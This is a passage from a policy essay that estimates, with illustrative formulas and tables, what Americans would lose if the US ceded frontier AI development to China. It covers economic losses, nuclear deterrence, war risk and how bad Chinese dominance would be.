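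American AI companies would also earn profits from foreigners, so the national loss is larger than 2.2% of what American users gain. World output is about 3.9 times American output. If AI benefits every country in proportion to its output, 2.2% of the worldwide gain equals about 9% of the American gain. If AI raised American incomes by 50%, the lost profits would be a little over 4% of what Americans would earn without AI.

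The result depends heavily on the assumption that companies keep 2.2% of the gain. If a few AI companies could keep 20% of the worldwide gain, the lost profits would equal nearly 80% of what AI was worth to Americans. AI companies may well keep more than the historical average, because a company that runs its model in its own data centers is harder to copy than one that sells machines. But competition lowers their share, and so far customers have switched easily between models. American firms would also still earn money from chips, cloud computing and the products they built on Chinese models.

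### Depending on a foreign supplier

The supplier's power is the hardest part to estimate. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that every country without its own frontier AI developer risks lasting irrelevance. He expects developers and their governments to favor domestic customers because they fear misuse and the copying of their models by foreigners, and because they may not have enough computing power for everyone.

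His evidence comes from the United States. In April 2026, Anthropic's initial list of partners for its Mythos model included no foreign firms or governments, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand the list. An executive order later gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. By late May, a handful of American firms had been using the most capable model for two months while everyone else waited. If China led, Beijing could restrict Americans' access to the best models in the same way.

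A small lag could matter a lot where AI systems compete directly. Leicht's examples are financial trading and cyberattack and defense, where a system is good enough only if it can match its opponent's. A six-month-old model may be adequate for processing insurance claims, but a trading firm using it could lose money every day to a rival with a newer one.

Higher prices can be treated as a longer lag. In the model of poorer countries, a firm automates a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, so a country that pays more for machines has to wait for their cost to fall further:

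Lag = h × log2(c)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and c is how many times as much the country pays for machines relative to its wages. With h at three years, a tenfold disadvantage means a ten-year lag. Americans would lag by about one year if a Chinese supplier charged them 25% more than its customers at home, and by three years if it charged them double. This calculation assumes that the supplier's charge is the whole cost of automation. A higher price for the AI model alone would matter less to a factory that spends most of its automation budget on robots.

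The main reply to Leicht is that customers can avoid depending on any one supplier. The developer of an open-weight model can't take it back once people have downloaded it, and several Chinese companies compete to sell similar models. But Leicht doubts that this will last, because keeping up with the frontier requires more and more computing power and Chinese firms are already moving away from open release. American withdrawal could speed up that shift, since a company that led the world might have less reason to give its best work away. Beijing could also order all Chinese companies to stop selling to Americans, so several Chinese suppliers would protect customers less than suppliers in several countries would.

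The United States would have more bargaining power than most of the countries Leicht worries about. It has Nvidia's chips, a huge market, and data centers that Chinese companies short of chips would want to rent. It could offer computing power in return for a promise that any model sold in China would go on sale in America at the same time. If the halt allowed American companies to reproduce what Chinese models could already do, the cost of copying would also limit what a Chinese supplier could charge.

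China could probably keep its strongest models from Americans for some months, but it would struggle to deny them AI good enough for ordinary work for years. Americans might lose more by refusing to buy Chinese AI. Leicht warns that countries may shut out foreign AI to protect their own, which would deprive their other firms of the best inputs and leave those firms needing protection too. The United States would have security reasons to ban Chinese models in many industries. If bans kept the country five years behind, they would cost 18% of income when AI adds 4 percentage points to annual growth, and 78% when it adds 30 points.

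Leicht concedes that countries on the periphery would still grow wealthier and healthier. They would lose mainly relative to the leaders. An estimate of Americans' income should count as a loss any extra income they would have earned if the United States had led, but not Chinese people's gains. Falling behind would also matter if it left the United States open to coercion, but that risk belongs under military power.

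### The cost of stopping now

A halt would also have immediate costs, because the AI boom supports spending and share prices. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) measures that support by running the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the boom in data centers. The construction and equipment have raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or $100 billion a year. Spending on them is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of the extra goes to imports, which don't add to American output. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6%.

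If the data-center boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after, according to Furman's simulation. That is well short of a recession. Some data-center spending would also continue if frontier development halted, since companies would still need data centers to run existing models.

The damage could be worse than the simulation suggests. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small responses and handles the financial system poorly. Developers are increasingly borrowing to pay for the data centers, and Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) finds that the structure of this debt hides some of the risk. A government order to stop would hurt all the lenders at once.

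Investors would lose a great deal. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched. The seven have more than tripled in value, so losing those gains would erase over two-thirds of their current value. Adding this loss to the profits that Americans lose to Chinese firms would be double counting, because a share price is already an estimate of future profits.

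Investors may also be overestimating how much profit AI companies will keep. In the NBER summary, Nordhaus considers a productivity boom in which technology firms keep 90% of the gains. That would justify a $6 trillion rise in their value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, but he estimates that innovators keep only 2.2%. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blames the technology-stock bubble on this kind of overestimate. (An alchemist who found a cheap way to make gold would also drive down its price.) If investors are making the same mistake about AI, some of the losses would occur even if the United States stayed in the race.

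But a halt would also free resources for other uses. Americans now spend about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, and Brookings estimates that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, or about $1.2 trillion at today's GDP. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP since 2023–24, and construction spending on factories has fallen by 22% over the past year. Furman's figures don't prove that AI caused these declines. But the economy is already at full employment, so builders, electricians and lenders who stopped working on data centers could probably find other work fairly soon.

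American businesses would lose little productivity at first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI's effect on productivity still appears small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Those firms could spend years learning to use the models that already exist.

### A rough value for b_N

These losses can be combined for illustration. Suppose transformative AI has been adding to growth for ten years in a world where America leads. In the world where it ceded, Americans are two years behind because of the delay and the wait for access, and a 25% higher price adds another year. Chinese firms keep the 2.2% of the worldwide gain that American firms would have kept. Jones's value of a year of life then converts the lost income into b_N, with γ measuring how quickly extra consumption loses its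 value:

| Growth added by AI | Income lost | b_N with γ = 2 | b_N with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 4% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4% a year | 14% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30% a year | 67% | 0.99 | 0.88 |

In the last row, b_N is fairly high even though Americans would lose two-thirds of their income, because they would still be more than six times as rich as they would have been without AI. The three-year lag applies only if the United States cedes. If China won while the United States was still competing, there would be no 18-month delay, and b_N would be a little higher.

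Later access to medicine would lower these values slightly. About three million Americans die each year. If AI eventually halves the death rate, each year of delay would mean about 1.5 million more deaths, or a little under half a percent of the population. Three years of delay would reduce b_N by roughly 0.01.

With growth of 4% a year from AI, b_N is therefore about 0.97 for income and health. The worked example uses 0.95, which allows for some other harms. Using 0.97 would reduce the loss from ceding only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09, because most of that loss comes from the chance that China's lead becomes decisive.

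## Whether an AI lead becomes military dominance, and how ceding changes the risk of war

A Chinese lead could also become decisive through force or the threat of it. In the worked example, d is 30%, and economic dominance accounts for about 14 points of that, which leaves about 16 for military dominance.

China's main obstacle would be the American nuclear arsenal. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. As long as the United States has one, even a much stronger China could not attack it without risking its own largest cities. The military part of d therefore depends mostly on whether AI could enable a disarming strike, which would destroy or block nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons before that country could use them.

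In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that an AI lead could not let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead could make such a strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

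### What a disarming strike would take

The attacker Pimpale describes must do five things within minutes of each other: prevent the victim from launching on warning of incoming missiles, hit every silo almost directly, sink the submarines at sea, destroy any missile launchers that move by road, and shoot down any missiles that survive.

A longer technical version, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, finds that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because bombers are then at known airfields and only some submarines are on patrol. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. Unlike China and Russia, the United States has no mobile land-based launchers, so after a successful surprise attack it would have to rely mainly on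 the submarines that were at sea.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To disarm the United States, China would have to find and track every American missile submarine on patrol, then destroy them all at once. Pimpale describes radar satellites that detect the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and laser satellites that can see about 200 meters down in clear weather. Both would lose a submarine after detecting it, so underwater drones would have to follow it. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. In that scenario, navies would have sensors by 2040 that nobody had expected before the end of the century, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

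The attacker would need near-perfect results, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If ten submarines were at sea and China had a 95% chance of destroying each one, it would have a 60% chance of destroying all ten. With a 99% chance for each, the figure rises to 90%. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

The United States could respond with decoys, which Fearon thinks can make the search arbitrarily difficult. He also reports a colleague's suggestion to station missile submarines in Lake Superior, beyond the reach of foreign navies. The United States could also build mobile launchers, though the same radar satellites would search for them. Even Pimpale accepts that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

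### Shooting down the missiles that survive

Missile defense would let an attacker miss a few targets. The existing American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to deploy thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

Suppose 100 American warheads survived, which is fewer than one submarine can carry. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, China would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. With interceptors that hit 55% of the time, that takes nine per warhead, or 900 in all. Even this assumes the misses are independent, but one good decoy might fool all nine interceptors.

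Fearon's countermeasures include missiles that change course unpredictably and weapons that don't fly. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defenses. A desperate government could also hide small nuclear devices in its rival's country. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs past the authorities, and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. But hiding nuclear weapons in Chinese cities would itself be extremely dangerous, and Fearon warns that measures to restore deterrence can carry serious risks.

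### Attacking the command system

China might instead try to stop the American president's orders from reaching the people who launch the missiles. It would have to break into the networks that carry warnings and orders, stay undetected, and block the messages at the right moment. The disruption would be temporary, so China would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks were restored.

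Pimpale doubts that AI could hack these systems outright, but he thinks tools like Anthropic's Mythos model could find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse the warning system or make leaders doubt what it shows. The United States can disconnect the most important systems from all other networks and give crews printed tables of random codes. These precautions are cheap compared with submarines, and they don't require frontier AI. They would not help if AI could manipulate or blackmail the officers, and Fearon admits he has no answer to that problem.

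### Drone armies and unknown weapons

AI might also help China design excellent autonomous weapons and build them in enormous numbers. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. But to try to conquer the United States itself with them, China would have to believe that Washington would accept conquest without using its nuclear weapons. Fearon also expects AI to favor defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can target them.

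Weapons nobody has thought of are the hardest to assess. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers "wonder weapons" such as a fully disarming cyberattack, and argues that powerful states would still struggle to turn military strength into the political results they want. AI might help design a pathogen that targets particular groups of people. Fearon thinks human genetic variation and the complexity of the immune system would make this difficult, but he takes the risk seriously. No one can prepare a specific defense against an unknown weapon, but nuclear retaliation would still deter its use if enough American missiles survived and Washington could tell who was responsible.

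### Would the countermeasures come in time?

Fearon's case rests on the difficulty of the whole attack rather than on any one countermeasure. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an attack that nobody can rehearse. Simulations could be wrong in ways that even a very capable AI could not detect, because there has never been a real disarming strike to check them against. A Chinese leader would have to risk the country's cities on an untested plan, while the United States would need only a few of its weapons to survive the strike.

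Pimpale answers with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of countering a weapon with the cost of the weapon itself. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defense will lose a spending contest, but it will win if AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile. A country with better AI could then outbuild every countermeasure.

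Pimpale's numbers don't quite support this. He forecasts that AI could cut military costs tenfold, but the interceptor in his example becomes 100 times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he gives, production and operations make up 31 to 51% of spending, and research, engineering and administration make up the rest. If AI made the rest free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce production costs by at least two-thirds. Pimpale has some reason to expect that, since the physical parts of a $100,000 satellite component may cost only a few thousand dollars.

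Time is a bigger problem for Fearon's view than cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only temporarily, because it could not improve its deterrent fast enough. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike. He assumed that AI would complete multi-day tasks by itself in the early 2030s, but METR already finds that public models can complete some 27-hour tasks, so this may happen sooner than he assumed. Still, building factories and launching rockets take time, and the United States would probably notice tens of thousands of new satellites.

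Fearon is more convincing about the first few years of a Chinese lead than about a lead that grows for a decade. Ceding makes a long lead more likely. As an illustration, give China a 40% chance of a large and lasting AI lead, a 50% chance that such a lead makes a disarming strike affordable, and a 40% chance that the United States then fails to restore its deterrent. Multiplied together, these give 8%, half of what the worked example needs. Adding the 14 points from economic dominance and leaving everything else unchanged gives:

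| View | Military part of d | Total d | Cost of ceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon mostly right | 2% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 8% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Worked example | 16% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Pimpale mostly right | 25% | 0.39 | 0.15 |

### What a surviving arsenal would protect

If the US nuclear arsenal survived, the American homeland would be fairly safe from conquest. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea very hard to invade, even though it has a tiny economy and only about 7% of America's population. Without them, it would need a powerful ally. America's far larger arsenal would similarly protect it from a much richer China. Military superiority has often not been enough even against countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

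The worked example values any decisive Chinese lead at 0.2 (b_D), which seems too low if China dominates economically but cannot disarm the United States. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that this outcome is worth 0.6. In the middle view, the loss from ceding then falls from 0.06 to 0.02. If Fearon is mostly right, ceding is better by about 0.02, because the example also assumes that ceding halves the risk of losing control of AI.

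American nuclear weapons protect Taiwan much less than they protect the United States. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage. Americans would accept a very high risk to prevent the occupation of California, but Beijing may well care more about Taiwan than Washington does.

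A Chinese AI lead would also bring direct military advantages around Taiwan. China's missiles already threaten American bases and ships in the western Pacific, and better targeting could help it disable them at the start of an attack. Fearon thinks a country that could penetrate its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while. The United States could put more of its missiles on submarines and road launchers, but it would have to do so before an attack.

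Japan and South Korea are an intermediate case. They depend on an American promise to risk nuclear war for them, and they might trust it less if American conventional forces fell behind. They could build their own nuclear weapons, and by Fearon's reasoning even a modest arsenal would do much to prevent an invasion. More nuclear-armed countries would also mean more chances for a crisis to go wrong.

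### War if the United States stays in

An American lead could frighten China into attacking first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they reason, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centers or chip plants before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They think a racing country can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or expect to win themselves.

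*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country knows that rivals will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI. This depends on sabotage being effective, which is doubtful. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a forum essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, took years of preparation and intelligence work. A superpower would guard its most important AI project much better than Iran guarded that program.

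Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's program, and the rival has nuclear weapons. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI improving itself very rapidly. The first reason is also weaker now that senior American officials have begun saying that the winner of the AI race wins everything.

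Beijing may not want to stop American companies. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst writing in the same volume as Fearon, notes that if China were content to follow closely, it would gain more from stealing American research than from destroying it. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

War could more easily begin in a crisis over something other than AI. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. Each side might also misjudge its strength, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and because its systems might be compromised without its knowledge. An ordinary confrontation over Taiwan would then be more dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a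 machine's analysis over their own judgment.

Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose the race, that racing could lead to war, and that everyone could lose control of AI. They argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence and that American talk of a race could provoke it to start. They recommend that the United States share safety research with its rivals and cooperate with them to avoid a race. Their argument weighs against racing harder, but it supports a one-sided halt only if the halt would calm China rather than tempt it.

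Mateusz disputes that racing for a decisive advantage is America's best option. If neither country can gain such an advantage, the race could leave two heavily armed rivals in something like the Cold War, with proxy wars that might escalate. If the United States gained a large but indecisive lead, it would have to attack or threaten China to make the lead permanent. It didn't strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, so it probably wouldn't attack China either, and Mateusz concludes that seeking the lead would be pointless. This argument overlooks the lead's defensive value, because a lead that the United States never uses to attack can still keep China from getting one. But if the United States can't gain a decisive advantage, China probably can't either, and the United States would then lose much less by ceding the race.

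### War if the United States cedes

If American companies stopped frontier development, China would lose its main reason to attack or sabotage them. It might also feel less pressure to automate its own forces. War could still start in other ways, and some of those would become more likely.

China could use superior cyberweapons to threaten American infrastructure and demand concessions. Washington could respond to threats against its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, as Fearon suggests, but each time it did so might lead to a real war. Beijing would also find an attack on Taiwan more promising if it expected to disable American forces quickly. This would raise w_C if the United States fought, because the result would be a great-power war. If the United States stood aside, Taiwan would bear most of the loss, and Americans' share would lower b instead.

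The United States might also strike first. Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about China applies equally to the United States if it sees China approaching superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, urges the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China develops it first. A president who had chosen to cede would probably be reluctant to attack, but a successor might not be.

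A reversible halt adds another danger. If the United States saw China pulling ahead and restarted its data centers, Beijing might try to stop the restart to protect its lead. It would be most tempted to do so when it had a large lead and feared losing it soon.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI, when each government has to guess what its rival can do. An 18-month delay would extend that period, but the added months might be calmer than if the two countries were racing, because Beijing could see that American development had stopped.

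### Building resilience whoever leads

Some of this danger is avoidable under either policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the arrival of AGI however it comes. The name recalls the Cold War idea of nuclear forces that could ride out an attack and still retaliate. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

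Mueller explains in his chapter that backup data centers and better security deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed, but the government has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint instead of threatening preventive war.

A country that ceded would need countermeasures against enemy weapons even more. It could deploy decoys, disconnected command networks and mobile launchers without building frontier models, and these would lower both the military part of d and the temptation for either side to strike. It would be harder to use old models to counter AI that finds new software flaws every week. The government could reduce that problem by exempting defensive military research from the halt, though Beijing might then doubt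 that the halt was real.

### How much war risk would cancel the cost of ceding

In the worked example, staying in is worth 0.756 and ceding 0.6525 before counting war. With war included:

Cost of ceding = 0.756(1 − w_S) − 0.6525(1 − w_C)

Each percentage point of w_S lowers the cost by about 0.0076, and each point of w_C raises it by about 0.0065. The two policies are equal when

w_S = 0.137 + 0.863w_C

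Ceding therefore breaks even at a w_S of about 14% if it removes all danger of war, and at 18% if it leaves a 5% danger. So ceding has to lower the risk of war by 13 or 14 percentage points to offset a loss of 0.10. If Fearon is mostly right, the loss is only 0.03, and a reduction of about three points offsets it. The middle view's loss of 0.06 requires about eight points, and the 0.15 in Pimpale's row about 21.

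These points are for a war as bad as loss of control, and lesser wars count in proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that a limited war around Taiwan would destroy 5% of what Americans value and a nuclear war would destroy 70%:

| Policy | Chance of limited war | Chance of nuclear war | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in | 8% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Ceding | 10% | 2% | 1.9% |

In this estimate, ceding makes a limited war more likely and a nuclear war less likely, which reduces the loss from ceding only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.097. Ceding would have to lower the probability of nuclear war by nearly 20 percentage points to offset the whole loss through that effect alone, and few of the arguments about preventive attack can justify a reduction that large.

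Someone who believes that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence should expect a higher risk of war under both policies, but should also use a higher d. If d is 0.6 and w_C is still 10%, ceding is worth 0.405, while staying in is worth 0.72 before counting war. Ceding is then better only if w_S exceeds 44%. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by recommending a verified agreement between the two countries, so that neither would have to fear the other's decisive lead.

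## How much worse a Chinese-led outcome would be for Americans

In the worked example, the value to Americans of a decisive Chinese lead (b_D) is 0.2, as bad as a gamble with an 80% chance of losing control of AI and a 20% chance of an American lead. That is an extreme view. With the example's other numbers unchanged, ceding stops being a loss once b_D rises above about 0.67.

How much Americans would lose depends on what Beijing did with a decisive lead.

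### Four degrees of dominance

The mildest outcome is Chinese commercial dominance. American hospitals, banks and power companies would run on Chinese AI, but Beijing would leave American institutions alone, and people would vote, worship and speak as they do now. They would be poorer than under an American lead, Chinese firms would hold a great deal of data about them, and they would have little protection if Beijing later decided to interfere.

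Beijing might also demand deference. Washington would shape its foreign policy to suit Beijing, and Americans would have to watch what they said about China. Finland lived roughly this way next to the Soviet Union. It kept its elections and market economy, but its politicians and newspapers avoided offending Moscow. An American president might have to end the alliance with Japan, and a university that invited a Chinese dissident to speak might lose the AI models its laboratories depend on. Chinese Americans and refugees from China would notice the change far more than most families, whose daily lives would stay much the same.

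Under political subordination, Beijing would decide who governs the United States. Americans might still vote, but only for candidates Beijing accepted, as in Hong Kong, where an official committee now vets everyone who runs for the legislature. Judges, police chiefs and editors would know that Beijing could remove them. Someone who organized a protest against Beijing's control could go to prison.

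The worst outcome is lock-in, where the Chinese Communist Party's rule over Americans becomes permanent. AI systems that obey the party do the policing and soldiering, so no strike or mutiny can end its rule. Daily life might look the same as under subordination, but people could not hope that their grandchildren would live differently, and nobody could stop the party if it turned on some group of Americans.

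If the American nuclear arsenal survived, China would find it hard to impose subordination or lock-in. It could still get deference through economic pressure.

### Beijing's record

The main reason to fear the worse outcomes is how the Party treats people it already governs. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* says that several hundred thousand Uyghurs remain unjustly imprisoned in Xinjiang and the authorities are forcibly assimilating Uyghurs and Tibetans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*, the US State Department first called the treatment of the Uyghurs genocide and crimes against humanity in January 2021, and has since repeated that judgment. Hong Kong is a closer precedent for the United States because it was a rich, open city with independent courts and a lively press before Beijing imposed its national security law in 2020.

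China also uses AI for this work. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes how the authorities use language models to automate censorship, extend surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), a Global Issues interview about those findings, gives the example of an Alibaba model that was shown a photograph of a protest over human rights in Xinjiang and described the protesters as "individuals in a public setting holding signs with incorrect statements". If American schools and newspapers relied on such models, Beijing could shape what Americans read about China without making threats or open demands, and commercial dominance could lead to deference.

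Beijing already tries to control what people abroad say about it. Human Rights Watch's *China repression deepens, extends abroad* (2026) reports that Beijing harasses the families of critics living overseas, and that threats against filmmakers were meant to shut down the IndieChina film festival in New York. Beijing also uses trade to punish speech it dislikes. In 2019, China's state broadcaster stopped showing NBA games after one team's general manager tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. In 2020, Beijing put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Australia didn't back down, and Beijing lifted the tariffs within four years. With a decisive lead in transformative AI, China would have much stronger tools, and a country in Australia's position might give in.

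This record makes deference the easiest outcome to predict, because China would be doing more of what it does now. It gives less reason to expect subordination, because the Party has been harshest in places it considers part of China, where it fears separatism or a challenge to its rule. Pearls and Irritations' *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* argues that Beijing uses its economic leverage abroad to win support for its territorial claims, especially over Taiwan, and doesn't push other countries to adopt its political system.

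### What China says it wants

The best-known study of China's stated aims, Kang, Wong and Chan's *What Does China Want?* (2025), supports that view. It analyzes 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and concludes that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". They argue that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and worries more about stability at home than about expansion. Pekingnology's reprint of the introduction adds its own argument that China's leaders would be hurt politically if they openly sought hegemony, because Beijing teaches schoolchildren and Party members that China does not seek it.

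One reader of the newsletter replied that rising powers rarely announce such ambitions. Imperial Japan, for instance, said it was freeing Asia from Western imperialism. China's official language would probably sound much the same whether or not it hoped to dominate. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) raises further objections. Counting mentions of "the United States" in Chinese sources misses the euphemisms Beijing normally uses to attack it. And even if China's goals haven't changed, it has taken more risks as it has grown stronger. The *Munich Security Report 2025* (Munich Security Conference, 2025) also quotes China's promise to "lead the reform of the global governance system", which suggests that it is concerned with more than its borders.

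Risk is the most important consideration here, because all the evidence about China's foreign policy comes from a time when other countries could resist it. A decisive AI lead would remove that resistance, and nobody knows how the Party, or any government, would behave without it.

### Could the Party's rule become permanent?

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, the army refused to shoot, the economy failed or a foreign enemy won a war. China changed course after Mao's death. Powerful AI could prevent most of these endings. If repression no longer needed human enforcers, as Anthropic argues, the army's refusal to shoot would not bring down the regime. A much richer economy is less likely to fail, and a decisive lead leaves no foreign enemy strong enough to win.

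Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how one AI project could end up in that position. Whoever builds the first AGI decides whose instructions it will follow. If AI then improves itself quickly enough, the project might be able to disarm other countries without bloodshed, automate nearly the whole economy and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Forethought calls this speculative and focuses mainly on how democracies should organize such a project, but the mechanism would work as well for Beijing. A leader could also design the systems to reject successors who tried to change course, so that his death would no longer create a chance for reform.

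Regimes do change, however. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses the V-Dem Institute's worldwide measurements of democracy, reports that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratize succeed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it covers only ten countries, and none of their governments could have replaced its police with machines. It also leaves out autocracies that never begin to democratize, and 44 countries are now moving toward autocracy.

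### Why the gap might be smaller

If AI makes the world vastly richer, a dominant China could treat Americans well at little cost. Suppose world output grew twentyfold. Giving Americans twice their present GDP, or about $66 trillion a year, would take less than 3% of it. A government that wanted to avoid unrest abroad might consider that worth paying. But wealth would also make surveillance cheaper, and Americans who depended on China's generosity could lose it if they displeased the Chinese government.

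*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, goes further and suggests that China would share the wealth from AGI more equally than the United States, where the very rich have taken most of the recent gains. This argument concerns how a government treats its own citizens. Even if it is right about China, Beijing would have no obvious reason to share that wealth with Americans.

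With a decisive lead in AI, the Party might also tolerate critics who could not threaten it, since rulers police speech partly because they fear losing power. So far, however, the Party has tightened its ideological control while China has become richer and stronger.

The better reason for optimism is that Beijing has little interest in governing distant peoples. Kang and his coauthors find no evidence that it wants to conquer countries it does not already claim. Running the United States would also bring Beijing constant trouble, and it would get most of what it has asked of foreigners if Americans simply deferred to it.

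### What Americans would give up for free elections

No published survey or forecast seems to estimate b_D. The payoffs in the game models, such as the 0.2 in Gan's paper on pauses, are assumptions. One survey, Adserà, Arenas and Boix's *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026), comes close to measuring part of it. They asked people in eight countries, about 2,000 of them Americans, to choose between pairs of imaginary societies. The societies varied randomly in the respondent's own income, the country's income, inequality, safety, health care and whether the government held free elections. From these choices, they estimated how much extra income would make up for the lack of free elections.

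The average American would give up free elections only for extra income equal to twice the US average, while the average Chinese respondent would do so for a quarter of China's average.

Jones's value of a year of life converts these prices to the scale used here. An American with an average income who gained twice that income would have three times as much. A year is worth 6 units at today's income and about 6.7 (with γ = 2) or 7.1 (with γ = 1) at three times that income. Elections are therefore worth 0.7 to 1.1 units, or 11 to 18% of the value of a year, and losing them and nothing else would leave Americans at roughly 0.82 to 0.89 on the scale. The same calculation for Chinese respondents gives a loss of 3 or 4%.

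Adserà and colleagues also found that people valued elections about equally at every income level they were asked to imagine, so it is reasonable to add the two values this way. But the respondents were choosing between invented countries, and few Americans have lived without elections. The question also left out foreign control, censorship and the fear of arrest, so subordination would be worse than the survey suggests. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, a similar experiment in six countries including the United States, also finds that people care most about living in a safe country with free elections.

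During the Berlin crisis, Time magazine reported a Gallup poll about something closer to foreign domination, which asked Britons whether they would "rather be Red than dead". In that poll, 31% chose Communism, 21% preferred nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer. Only 3% thought they had a good chance of living through such a war. If nuclear war counts as 0, the 21% were giving Communist rule a negative value. Time called the question loaded, and the poll is weak evidence about Americans today, but it suggests that people disagree about b_D far more than they would about a loss of income.

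### A range for b_D

Estimating the difference requires a value and a probability for each outcome. These values are illustrative. Commercial dominance gets 0.9, a little less than an indecisive Chinese lead, because Americans would be more dependent. Deference gets 0.8. Subordination gets 0.5, a loss about three times as large as the survey implies for elections alone. Lock-in gets 0.2, to allow for atrocities that nobody could stop.

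| View of China | Commercial dominance | Deference | Subordination | Lock-in | b_D | Cost of ceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited aims | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Middle | 25% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 0.66 | 0.00 |
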